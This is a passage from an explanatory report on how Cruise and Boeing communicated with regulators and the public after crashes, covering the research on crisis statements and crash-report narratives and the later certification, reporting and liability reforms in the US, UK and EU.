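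Two days later a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the claim on 6 October. Staff did not remove the "complete stop" line from their notes for reporters until 13 October. Vogt described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, about 20 minutes after the DMV announced it was suspending Cruise's permits.

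### "The video speaks for itself"

Cruise planned to play the officials the full video and wait for questions. In notes from a meeting before the NHTSA call, a deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The engineer presenting the video had an answer ready in case anyone asked about that movement.

Nobody at NHTSA asked about the car moving again, because the agency's staff had not seen it happen. The engineer's home internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video after the impact to take questions and did not restart it. According to some of those present, he remarked that nobody would want to move a car with someone trapped beneath it. He was probably talking about the rescue, but officials who had not seen the whole video could easily have concluded that the car had not moved again. Afterwards, one of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague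 that the video had cut out before the car moved again. The lawyer expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the full version.

The DMV and Cruise still disagree about what the DMV saw an hour later. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise showed the DMV a different video ten days later, an official reportedly asked what had happened to "the 9 camera view". The full video had nine panels, so the question fits Cruise's account, but it doesn't show that the video played to the end.

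Cruise's approach was to let officials see what happened by showing them the video. The afternoon meeting with the city's agencies is the best test of that approach, because this time the video played properly. The officials noticed the movement, asked to see it again, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting were watching the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The approach could therefore work if people could see the video. But Cruise's staff did not tell NHTSA or the DMV about the movement once the company knew that the connection had failed, although one sentence would have been enough.

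### Leaving something out and saying something false

Cruise's most serious omission in legal terms was in its written report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging. Federal rules required Cruise to describe the events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and lawyers who did know had the chance to correct it. Before filing a second report on 10 October, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and Cruise told NHTSA in the report that it had nothing to add. The third report, in November, was the first to mention "pulling the individual forward", after GM had pressed for this.

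*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, explains that the omission made the first report inaccurate because NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash. Prosecutors did not point to an untrue sentence in the report. An omission can therefore amount to a false statement when someone is entitled to a complete answer.

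Cruise's head of communications was right that the company did not owe reporters such an answer. But Cruise had told them that the car stopped, so its silence left a misleading claim uncorrected. The SEC had made a similar point about the press release in which Boeing vouched for the 737 MAX without mentioning the planned fix to its software.

The DMV treated Cruise's silence as grounds for suspension. According to CBS News, it cited both a rule against misrepresenting the safety of the technology and the danger posed by the cars themselves. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) also challenged a public statement, Vogt's claim in the blog post of 24 October that Cruise "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The commission received the video only on 19 October,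 after formally requesting it. Cruise's employee recalled offering to show it during the first phone call, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account. The commission's analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive its regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The firm's best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA on the afternoon after the crash and showed it to three city agencies. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have shared the video with other agencies, and the DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

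The law firm also recorded evidence that points the other way. Two people had heard that a Cruise employee who attended the DMV meeting was relieved afterwards, and one of them remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The firm replied that relief does not prove an earlier plan to deceive. That is true, but it matters less than the firm suggests, because an employee who realised that the DMV had missed the dragging could still have told the agency. The firm interviewed no regulators, so its account of the disputed meetings comes mostly from Cruise's side.

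In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office described the facts in much the same way as the law firm had, including the failed attempt to show the video. The charge still seems to contradict the law firm's finding, though "influence" is broader than "deceive". Cruise, like Boeing in 2021, settled the case, so neither its admission nor the law firm's finding has been tested at trial.

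On the press, the evidence of intent is much clearer. Cruise's leaders discussed whether to correct the public account and decided not to.

### The penalties and the end of the service

| Date | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no end date |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 settlement |
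| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2024 | GM | Stopped funding the robotaxi business |

Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and issued an update that would have kept the taxi still after the impact. Vogt resigned that month, and 11 employees involved in the briefings had left by January.

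Cruise settled with the commission for the legal maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reported that San Francisco's transport agency wanted an independent investigation, but the commission declined and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to the same article.

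NHTSA's consent order required Cruise to report on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and to meet the agency every quarter. Cruise also had to correct its reports on four other crashes. Its agreement with prosecutors required it to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the law firm's findings and for no longer employing the people responsible.

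The three official penalties come to about $2.1 million, little compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The DMV's director had been due at Cruise's offices the morning after the crash to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. Within weeks, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and it never resumed its public robotaxi service. GM gave up on robotaxis 14 months after the crash, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars.

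## What studies of company statements and crash reports have found

Communication researchers have also studied what Boeing and Cruise said after their crashes. They mostly treat the statements as attempts to protect a reputation, so they examine the company's aims and how people reacted rather than whether the statements were true. Other researchers have studied the crash reports that companies must file with US regulators. These studies are more useful for judging accuracy, because each report contains both the company's description of the crash and separately recorded facts.

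### Two theories of crisis statements

Most of the text studies draw on two theories. According to image repair theory, which the communication scholar William Benoit developed in the 1990s, a company's reputation is in danger when people believe that something offensive has happened and that the company is responsible. In this theory, people's beliefs matter more than what actually happened. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory covers many of the same responses but also recommends when to use them. The company should apologise or compensate people if the public holds it largely responsible, but can be more defensive otherwise.

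| What the company does | Benoit's category | Coombs's category |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the accusation or blames someone else | Denial | Denial, including scapegoating |
| Says it meant no harm or lacked control | Evading responsibility | Excuse |
| Makes the event seem less bad | Reducing offensiveness | Justification |
| Promises to fix the problem | Corrective action | No separate category |
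| Says sorry | Mortification | Apology |
| Stresses its good record | Bolstering, a way of reducing offensiveness | Reminder |

Researchers code a company's statement by assigning each passage to a category. In *Taking a Nosedive*, Ndone (2024) codes a passage from Boeing's November 2018 release on the Lion Air crash as shifting blame. In that passage, Boeing pointed out that Indonesia's preliminary report did not state whether the pilots had carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure. The coding is reasonable, since the passage draws attention to the pilots. But the passage was also true, and investigators later found that the pilots had never cut power to the stabiliser motor.

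### Three studies of Boeing

Ndone examined five statements by Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and found denial and blame-shifting alongside condolences and an apology. Ndone thought these undercut each other, because a company cannot convincingly apologise while denying it did anything wrong. Ndone also thought Boeing was too slow and should have tried "stealing thunder", which means disclosing bad news before anyone else does.

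That criticism is sensible, but Ndone did not measure how anyone reacted to the statements, and some details in the article are unreliable. For example, Ndone faults Muilenburg for never assuring people that the mistake would not recur, despite having quoted his promise that such accidents would "never happen again".

Heikkinen's master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, *Repairing the Company's Image* (2020), uses more systematically chosen material. It covers every accident-related release that Boeing issued in the 79 days after each crash. Five releases, totalling 1,161 words, came before the second crash, and 15, totalling 7,276 words, came after it. Heikkinen combined the two theories into one set of categories. Bolstering was the most common strategy in both periods, and Boeing promised corrective action more often after the second crash. Denial and blame-shifting also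 appeared, but less often.

Heikkinen also looked at how Boeing began its sentences. Readers tend to treat the start of a sentence as common ground and the rest as new information, so a writer can use the opening to present a disputed claim as settled. A writer who begins with "The safety of our aircraft", for example, treats the aircraft's safety as a given. Boeing most often began by referring to itself and then said something flattering. It used openings to shape readers' perceptions more often after the second crash.

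The largest of the three studies, *A corpus-assisted perspective on corporate wrongdoing* (2025), used software to find the subjects that came up unusually often in 31,872 words of Boeing's releases, then compared those subjects with Coombs's strategies. The results suggest that Boeing emphasised its safety record, projected confidence and offered "clarity and transparency", although legal risk limited what it could say.

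The finding about transparency calls for some caution because this method identifies words that suggest openness and can't detect missing facts. Boeing's November 2018 release left out the planned software update, but including it would not have changed the number of reassuring words.

### Cruise's posts and the replies

In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues (2026) also studied the public's reaction. They collected the 29 posts that Cruise published on X between its October 2023 crash in San Francisco and June 2024, along with 433 public replies.

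In early October Cruise mostly pointed to the human driver who had hit the pedestrian first, which the researchers call scapegoating. It also wrote about innovation and the benefits of automated cars. In late October it disclosed more. After five months of silence, it posted again in March 2024 about innovation and corrective action. The researchers did not code any of the posts as an apology.

About 59% of the replies were positive, 21% negative and 20% neutral. Sentiment was positive in October 2023, turned negative in April 2024 and recovered by June. Testa and colleagues conclude that defensive messages can improve how people see a new technology while responsibility for a crash is still unclear, though they stress that they found only an association.

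Even the association is questionable. The researchers scored the replies with a word list, a method that handles sarcasm and criticism badly. A reply asking why anybody should trust Cruise to protect pedestrians is critical, but it contains two positive words, "trust" and "protect". In early October, the most common theme in the replies was blaming the automated car, at 27%, which is hard to reconcile with a positive mood. Almost two-thirds of all the replies came on two days in late October, so the sample for the early posts is small.

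Cruise was also partly responsible for the uncertainty about who was at fault, because it blamed the other driver before telling the public about the dragging. If people did react well to the early posts, they were reacting to an incomplete account. The researchers' advice that companies not assign blame before anyone has established the facts is better than this finding.

### Strategy is not accuracy

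None of these four studies set out to compare the company's statements, line by line, with what investigators found. Heikkinen explicitly takes no position on whether the allegations against Boeing were true. It is possible to make a rough comparison for a few of the passages that the researchers quote:

| Statement | How researchers coded it | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing: the preliminary report does not state whether the pilots followed the procedure | Shifting blame (Ndone) | True |
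| Cruise: a hit-and-run driver threw the pedestrian into the path of its car | Scapegoating (Testa and colleagues) | True |
| Cruise: the car tried to pull over after the collision, "pulling the pedestrian forward" | Justification (Testa and colleagues) | True, but about three weeks late |
| Cruise: it "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video | Corrective action (Testa and colleagues) | Disputed; one regulator got the video only after formally requesting it |

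The two statements that blamed someone else were accurate, while the most doubtful statement was in the most respectable category. Four examples cannot show how common this is, but they show that the categories do not reliably indicate how honest a statement is. The coding is also partly subjective. Testa and colleagues quote two posts from October 2023 as examples of corrective action, but their results table shows none for that month. Two people coded the posts and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often the coders had agreed.

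### What companies leave out of crash reports

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). Each report has fixed fields, such as whether an airbag deployed, and a narrative in the company's own words. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compiled reports of 2,450 incidents and used a language model to turn the narratives into data.

Using incidents from 2021 to 2024, Jang found that automated cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. Single-vehicle crashes were also rarer for automated cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into automated cars about eight times as often as automated cars ran into them.

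These figures describe the mix of crashes, not their frequency. Jang cites a 2026 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

The paper also shows how much the narratives leave out. The language model read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Jang then looked at crashes that the model had judged too minor to report, although the fixed fields recorded an injury, an airbag or the name of a police agency. In nearly all of them, the company had not mentioned that fact in its narrative:

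| Fact in the fixed fields | Filings | Narratives found to omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployed | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

The true rates are at least this high and probably higher, because Jang searched for omissions only among crashes the model had classified as minor. If a company left out an airbag deployment but mentioned an ambulance, the model would have classified the crash as reportable, and Jang would not have counted the omission.

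The companies had entered these facts elsewhere in the same filing, so they were not hiding them from NHTSA. But someone who reads only the narratives will think some crashes were milder than they were. Cruise's omission was more serious, because its first report left out the dragging altogether.

The narratives also seem to influence judgements about which car hit which. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model's answer matched in only seven, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Jang thinks the model picked up the companies' way of describing events. The number of crashes is small and some of the errors may come from the model rather than the narratives, but the result is a good reason not to rely on AI summaries of company crash reports.

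Some quirks in the data make the companies look worse. Fleet operators often tow an automated car because it cannot continue by itself, even when the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash therefore overstates how bad these crashes were.

### Why counting incidents is not enough

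In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against ranking companies by their crash reports. Regulators collect the reports to spot problems, and a count that works well for that can mislead when used to compare safety.

The most obvious problem with comparing the number of crash reports is that companies' vehicles travel different distances. A company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 2 million miles, although it has filed four times as many reports. Even crash rates can mislead, as Tesla's comparison of its own cars with all US vehicles did. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data will also learn of crashes that a rival without such data would miss, so its vehicles may look more dangerous.

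The paper presents no new data, but it identifies a problem that is harder to solve, which is that the company usually has the best information about mileage and crashes but also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues think companies' own safety studies can still be useful, but they want companies to explain their methods and let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible. Jang notes that only a few operators publish their mileage, so outsiders often can't do this at present.

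### Why companies keep the data to themselves

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked with crash and near-crash data at different organisations, mostly companies developing automated cars. All of them saw benefits in sharing the data. One, in the San Francisco Bay Area, said it was "crazy" how many automated cars drove around the region collecting the same data.

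The interviewees worried more about what competitors could learn from the data than about privacy or the volume of data. Competitors could find out how a company defined a dangerous situation, how it had built its software and where that software tended to fail. The interviewees did not see privacy or volume as serious obstacles, since their companies already blurred faces and had ways of handling large files. Companies also spend a lot of money finding the few important moments in hours of ordinary driving. One engineering manager described an in-house team of 600 to 700 people who labelled data.

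Some interviewees also worried about legal liability. Crash data can show that a driver was looking at a phone, and customers might stop agreeing to data collection if companies released such evidence. Tesla's public account of the Key Largo crash shows that a company will sometimes release it when it helps the company's case.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. Nearly all the interviewees were engineers, researchers or technical managers. Lawyers and executives, who probably have the final say over what a company releases after a fatal crash, might have put more weight on lawsuits. Still, commercial secrecy is a plausible reason companies share so little when nobody is suing them. The interviewees were more open to schemes in which companies improve a shared model without exchanging the underlying data.

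### Does the nearest human take the blame?

Companies' accounts of crashes often focus on the pilot or driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is part of a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, by accident or by design, which protects the technology. Elish is concerned with people who had only limited control over what went wrong.

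One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage, which drew on press releases from the plant's managers and from officials, blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator, and managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

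*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests why people blame the operator. The nearest human is often the easiest person to sue, and observers can see that person's failure to step in much more easily than the decisions that engineers and managers made years earlier.

Several fatal crashes show how far the argument holds:

| Crash | The human's error | What the company controlled | Who took the blame |
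|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 2009 | Pulled the aircraft into a stall | Training, and warnings about earlier incidents | The companies blamed the pilots; a court convicted the companies in 2026, and they are appealing |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Watched a video instead of the road | Braking software, and the number of operators in the car | The operator pleaded guilty; prosecutors did not charge Uber |
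| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | Looked for a dropped phone | Where Autopilot would work, and how it monitored drivers | A jury put 67% on the driver and 33% on Tesla, which is appealing |
| Tesla, Spring, 2021 | Drove drunk and much too fast | Nothing that investigators linked to the cause | Early reports blamed the car; investigators blamed the driver |

Many early accounts do blame the human operator, as Elish argues, but formal proceedings often spread the blame more widely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to Air France 447 and quotes Elish's argument that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilot was the only part of the system left to blame. The French appeal court later found fault with Airbus and Air France without relying on an autopilot malfunction. The Spring crash does not fit Elish's pattern, because the early accounts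 blamed the machine.

The Tempe crash is the hardest to judge. The outcome was as expected from Elish's argument, but the operator could probably have avoided the pedestrian or slowed the car by watching the road. *What's my role?* (2024), which maps out the responsibilities in this crash, finds the operator blameworthy for not monitoring the road and also faults Uber for not checking that its operators stayed alert. It was therefore fair to blame the operator, but Uber should have shared the blame.

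*Unsafe at any AUC* uses the term more loosely, for a human who takes the blame "whether or not the operator's agency contributes to avoiding failure". That definition would cover almost any blamed operator, including one who could easily have prevented the crash. Elish's emphasis on limited control is more useful because investigators can check what the person knew, how much time there was and what would have worked. The Lion Air pilots, who did not know that MCAS existed, fit Elish's description much better than Uber's operator does.

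## How the disputes changed certification, reporting and liability rules

Some of these disputes have changed the law. The 737 MAX crashes led the US Congress to rewrite the rules for how the FAA certifies airliners. The newer rules for cars have more mixed origins, and some would probably exist even without the crashes in these cases.

| Rule | What lay behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
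|---|---|---|
| US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 2020 | The 737 MAX crashes | In force, partly carried out |
| FAA rule on system safety assessments, 2024 | Mostly older accidents | In force since September 2024 |
| NHTSA's crash reporting order, 2021 | Crashes involving driver assistance and automated cars | Loosened in June 2025 |
| UN Regulation 157 | The arrival of Level 3 cars | In force since January 2021 |
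| California's case against Tesla | The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | Ruling against Tesla in December 2025, no suspension |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A review by the Law Commissions | Government aims for full operation in the second half of 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | A review of liability for digital products | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

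### The 2020 Act

Parts of the Act describe systems much like MCAS. The maker of an airliner must tell the FAA how its automated flight controls work and how they can fail, as Elias explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). It must also disclose any handling problem that software must correct for the aircraft to meet the rules, and report any new information it learns later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579* says the committee's investigation of the MAX informed an earlier version of the bill.

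A manufacturer that fails to disclose such information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is much less than the $243.6 million fine in Boeing's first criminal settlement, though one design could involve several violations. The FAA can also fine an individual who knowingly lies on the company's behalf and revoke that person's airline pilot certificate.

These disclosures go to the regulator, so the Act does little to stop a company from giving the public a selective account after a crash. It does more to inform pilots, because manuals must now describe automated flight control systems and explain what to do when one goes wrong. Boeing's manuals did not do this for MCAS.

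Congress also addressed the sales pressure behind that omission. Boeing had offered Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots turned out to need simulator training. The Act bans financial incentives of this kind. It also bars manufacturers from promising a buyer how much training pilots will need before the FAA has approved that training, unless they include a clear disclaimer.

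A company that wants to change an existing airliner design must show, with test data, analysis or other technical evidence, that it has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Those assumptions must also fit what human factors experts generally accept. Congress didn't set a response time in seconds and left that to the experts. In early 2021 the FAA was only starting to review the research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts, according to one of its presentations (FAA, 2021).

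The Act still lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, but it adds limits. The FAA must approve each of these employees, and may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also bars supervisors from threatening or harassing these employees over their FAA work, or giving them other duties that interfere with it.

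The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews to prioritise warnings. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked such a system and were still awaiting approval, so Congress exempted them that month. In return, Boeing had to give the MAX fleet an additional, computed check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. The trade seems reasonable, since both changes address problems that the crews of the two crashed aircraft faced, but it also shows how soon Congress was willing to relax its own deadline.

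### How far the FAA has carried it out

The FAA has done much of what the Act asked, often late:

| Task | Deadline in the Act | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint experts to review delegated approval and safety culture | January 2021 | Appointed them in January 2023 |
| Require manufacturers to run safety management systems | About January 2023 | Issued the rule in April 2024 |
| Issue a rule on safety assessments for design changes | December 2022 | Proposed a rule that month and issued it in August 2024 |

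A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding and controlling risks, and it includes a confidential channel for employees to raise concerns. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to have one beyond airlines.

The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in March 2025, lists other changes. Manufacturers must now disclose all new systems and planned changes in a single document at the start of an application to amend a design. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents. Since late 2021, the panels that assess training needs have also included airline pilots with varying levels of experience. The list includes no penalty for failing to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA has also proposed writing the disclosure duty into its regulations, which would make a certification plan compulsory for every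 applicant.

Auditors have been less positive. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, called those processes ineffective. The FAA had not shown how it would resolve allegations that Boeing put undue pressure on employees doing the agency's work, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The agency also had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked. The audit covered factories and suppliers, so it offers little evidence on whether the FAA now examines designs properly. But pressure on delegated staff is a problem in both kinds of work, and Congress had outlawed it almost four years earlier.

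In a separate audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA office that investigates whistleblowers' complaints had only partly met the Act's requirements. The Senate Commerce Committee had asked for a broader, independent review of whether the FAA was complying with the reforms, and these two audits cover only parts of that question.

The expert panel produced 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing. The FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it had accepted them all. Congress has since extended several of the Act's provisions and added yearly training for delegated staff, according to FAA testimony.

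The FAA (2026) announced that from 20 July 2026 Boeing could again issue the airworthiness certificate for every finished 737 MAX and 787. The agency had taken over this job for the MAX in 2019. Before returning it in full, the FAA had Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months it found comparable production quality in both. This is a sensible test of whether Boeing can check an aircraft against an approved design, but it can't show whether Boeing would be candid about a flaw in the design itself. In November the inspector general opened another audit, of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026)).

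### Would the 2024 safety rule have caught MCAS?

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) mainly concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For instance, a backup part may have been broken for months, so that one more failure would cause a disaster.

The FAA sorts failures by how bad their effects would be and sets a maximum probability for each category:

| Effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
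|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About one in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |
| Hazardous | About one in 10 million |
| Major | About one in 100,000 |

The new rule adds limits for cases where a latent failure and one more failure would together be catastrophic. If the designer cannot practically eliminate the combination, the chance that the latent failure is present must be no more than one in 1,000, and the chance of the other failure must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. A design that only just meets both limits is still not acceptable, because the combined chance is one in 100 million per flight hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophe. The designer must therefore make one of the failures ten times less likely, or split that reduction between the two.

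MCAS had a different problem, because a single visible sensor failure activated it, which Boeing's "major" rating allowed. The ban on single failures was also not new. The FAA had accidentally dropped it from its general rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it, and it remained explicit for flight controls. The main issue was therefore the rating, which depended on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

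The 2024 rule is arguably weaker than the old one on crew warnings and responses. The old text required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would get and the action it would have to take. The FAA moved this into guidance, reasoning that the regulation should set the required result and leave methods to advisory documents. Any real protection against another MCAS therefore comes from the Act's requirement for realistic assumptions about pilots, and from FAA staff who are prepared to challenge a manufacturer's rating.

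The rule's history also suggests that the MAX was not the main reason for it. The FAA says the rule addresses NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and much of the text comes from working groups that started in the 1990s. The FAA expected almost no extra cost because manufacturers already had to meet very similar European requirements.

### Europe's own review

European regulators had long relied heavily on the FAA's work when they approved American aircraft. After the second MAX crash, EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, carried out a wider review of the flight controls and flew its own tests.

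EASA reached nearly the same result as the FAA. Elias notes that regulators in Europe and several other places generally followed the American lead, and the EU cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, about two months after the FAA. One difference was that EASA allowed crews to stop a false stick shaker warning by pulling a circuit breaker. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the stick shaker had run until landing.

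EASA's closer scrutiny means Boeing has to convince a second regulator. But this scrutiny depends largely on how EASA chooses to use its powers, so it could weaken as time passes after the crashes.

### Reporting car crashes

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021, after years of Autopilot crashes and the NTSB's complaint that NHTSA waited for problems to occur. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance or an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The window is needed because software may switch itself off just before a collision, as Autopilot did in Key Largo.

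The order has had some effect. NHTSA used it to penalize Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report the dragging, and in August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 made the order less demanding. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer need to report a driver-assistance crash that qualifies only because a car was towed, or a minor automated-driving crash with less than $1,000 of damage. The changes remove some trivial reports and give companies time to check their facts, but they also make it harder to compare new crash counts with old ones. The counts were already difficult to use because, as Lin and colleagues point out, several reports may describe the same crash and the initial information may be unverified.

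Companies may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the system was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. These are often the details an outsider most needs to check a company's public account. Tesla regularly withholds the description, as it did for the 2026 crash in Clute, Texas. A company can therefore quote its own data on social media when that helps its case and otherwise keep the matching part of its federal report confidential.

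In early 2026 members of the US House proposed the SELF DRIVE Act. It would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough. It would also let a company sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year under exemptions from federal safety standards, up from 2,500.

### Recording who was in control

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires a car to log when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. European countries and Japan apply the regulation, but the US does not. In 2017, Germany began requiring owners of such cars to make the log available to people with a claim after an accident.

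A log like this would settle many arguments about who or what was driving, but it would not show why a driver acted, which is the main uncertainty about the crash in Katy, Texas. The regulation also doesn't apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, which most of the disputes have been about.

Ordinary event recorders cover more cars. The EU has required them in all new cars since July 2024. The US does not require them, but it regulates what they record if a manufacturer installs them. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the time they must record before a crash from five seconds to 20, with a first compliance date of September 2027.

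The Mountain View crash shows why a longer recording helps. Autosteer turned the car towards the barrier 5.9 seconds before impact, so a five-second recording would have begun after the turn. Investigators saw the turn only because Tesla's own, more detailed logs went back further. A standard recorder still may not show whether Autopilot or the driver was steering, so investigators would often still need the manufacturer's data.

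### What a company may call its software

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both names deceptive. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

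In December the DMV adopted the finding that Tesla had advertised falsely, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any halt to sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and so avoided a sales halt, according to a Claims Journal headline. Tesla then asked a state court to overturn the finding.

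Tesla objected that no customer had complained in the case. That is a fair point about the evidence, but a misleading name can do harm without prompting complaints. The driver in Key Largo said Elon Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, yet he believed Autopilot would brake for a parked car. The case over the name took more than three years and ended without a fine or a suspension, but as a result Tesla dropped a name that an NTSB board member had criticised in 2017.

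Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two criminal offences for misleading marketing. The first is using certain protected terms to market a car that the government has not authorised as self-driving. The government has consulted on protecting words such as "self-driving" and "driverless". The second is communicating in a way likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself safely without monitoring. Both offences carry up to two years in prison.

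The Act also punishes companies that give the government false safety information about an automated vehicle, or leave out information that matters to its safety. The maximum sentence is normally two years, but rises to 14 if the offence is connected to a death or serious injury. Cruise's first report to NHTSA contained the kind of omission such a law is meant to deter. A misleading statement to reporters about a particular crash would not obviously fall under any of these offences.

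The same Act provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. The government aims to have the whole scheme operating in the second half of 2027. The ban on protected terms depends on regulations that list them.

### The EU's new liability law

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers could argue about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it is built into a car, downloaded or used through the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

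A manufacturer also stays responsible for software it continues to control. Under the old law, it could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect came from a later update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive makes the proof easier in several steps:

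1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form that people can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
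3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
4. Some cases remain too technically complex to prove even after disclosure. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

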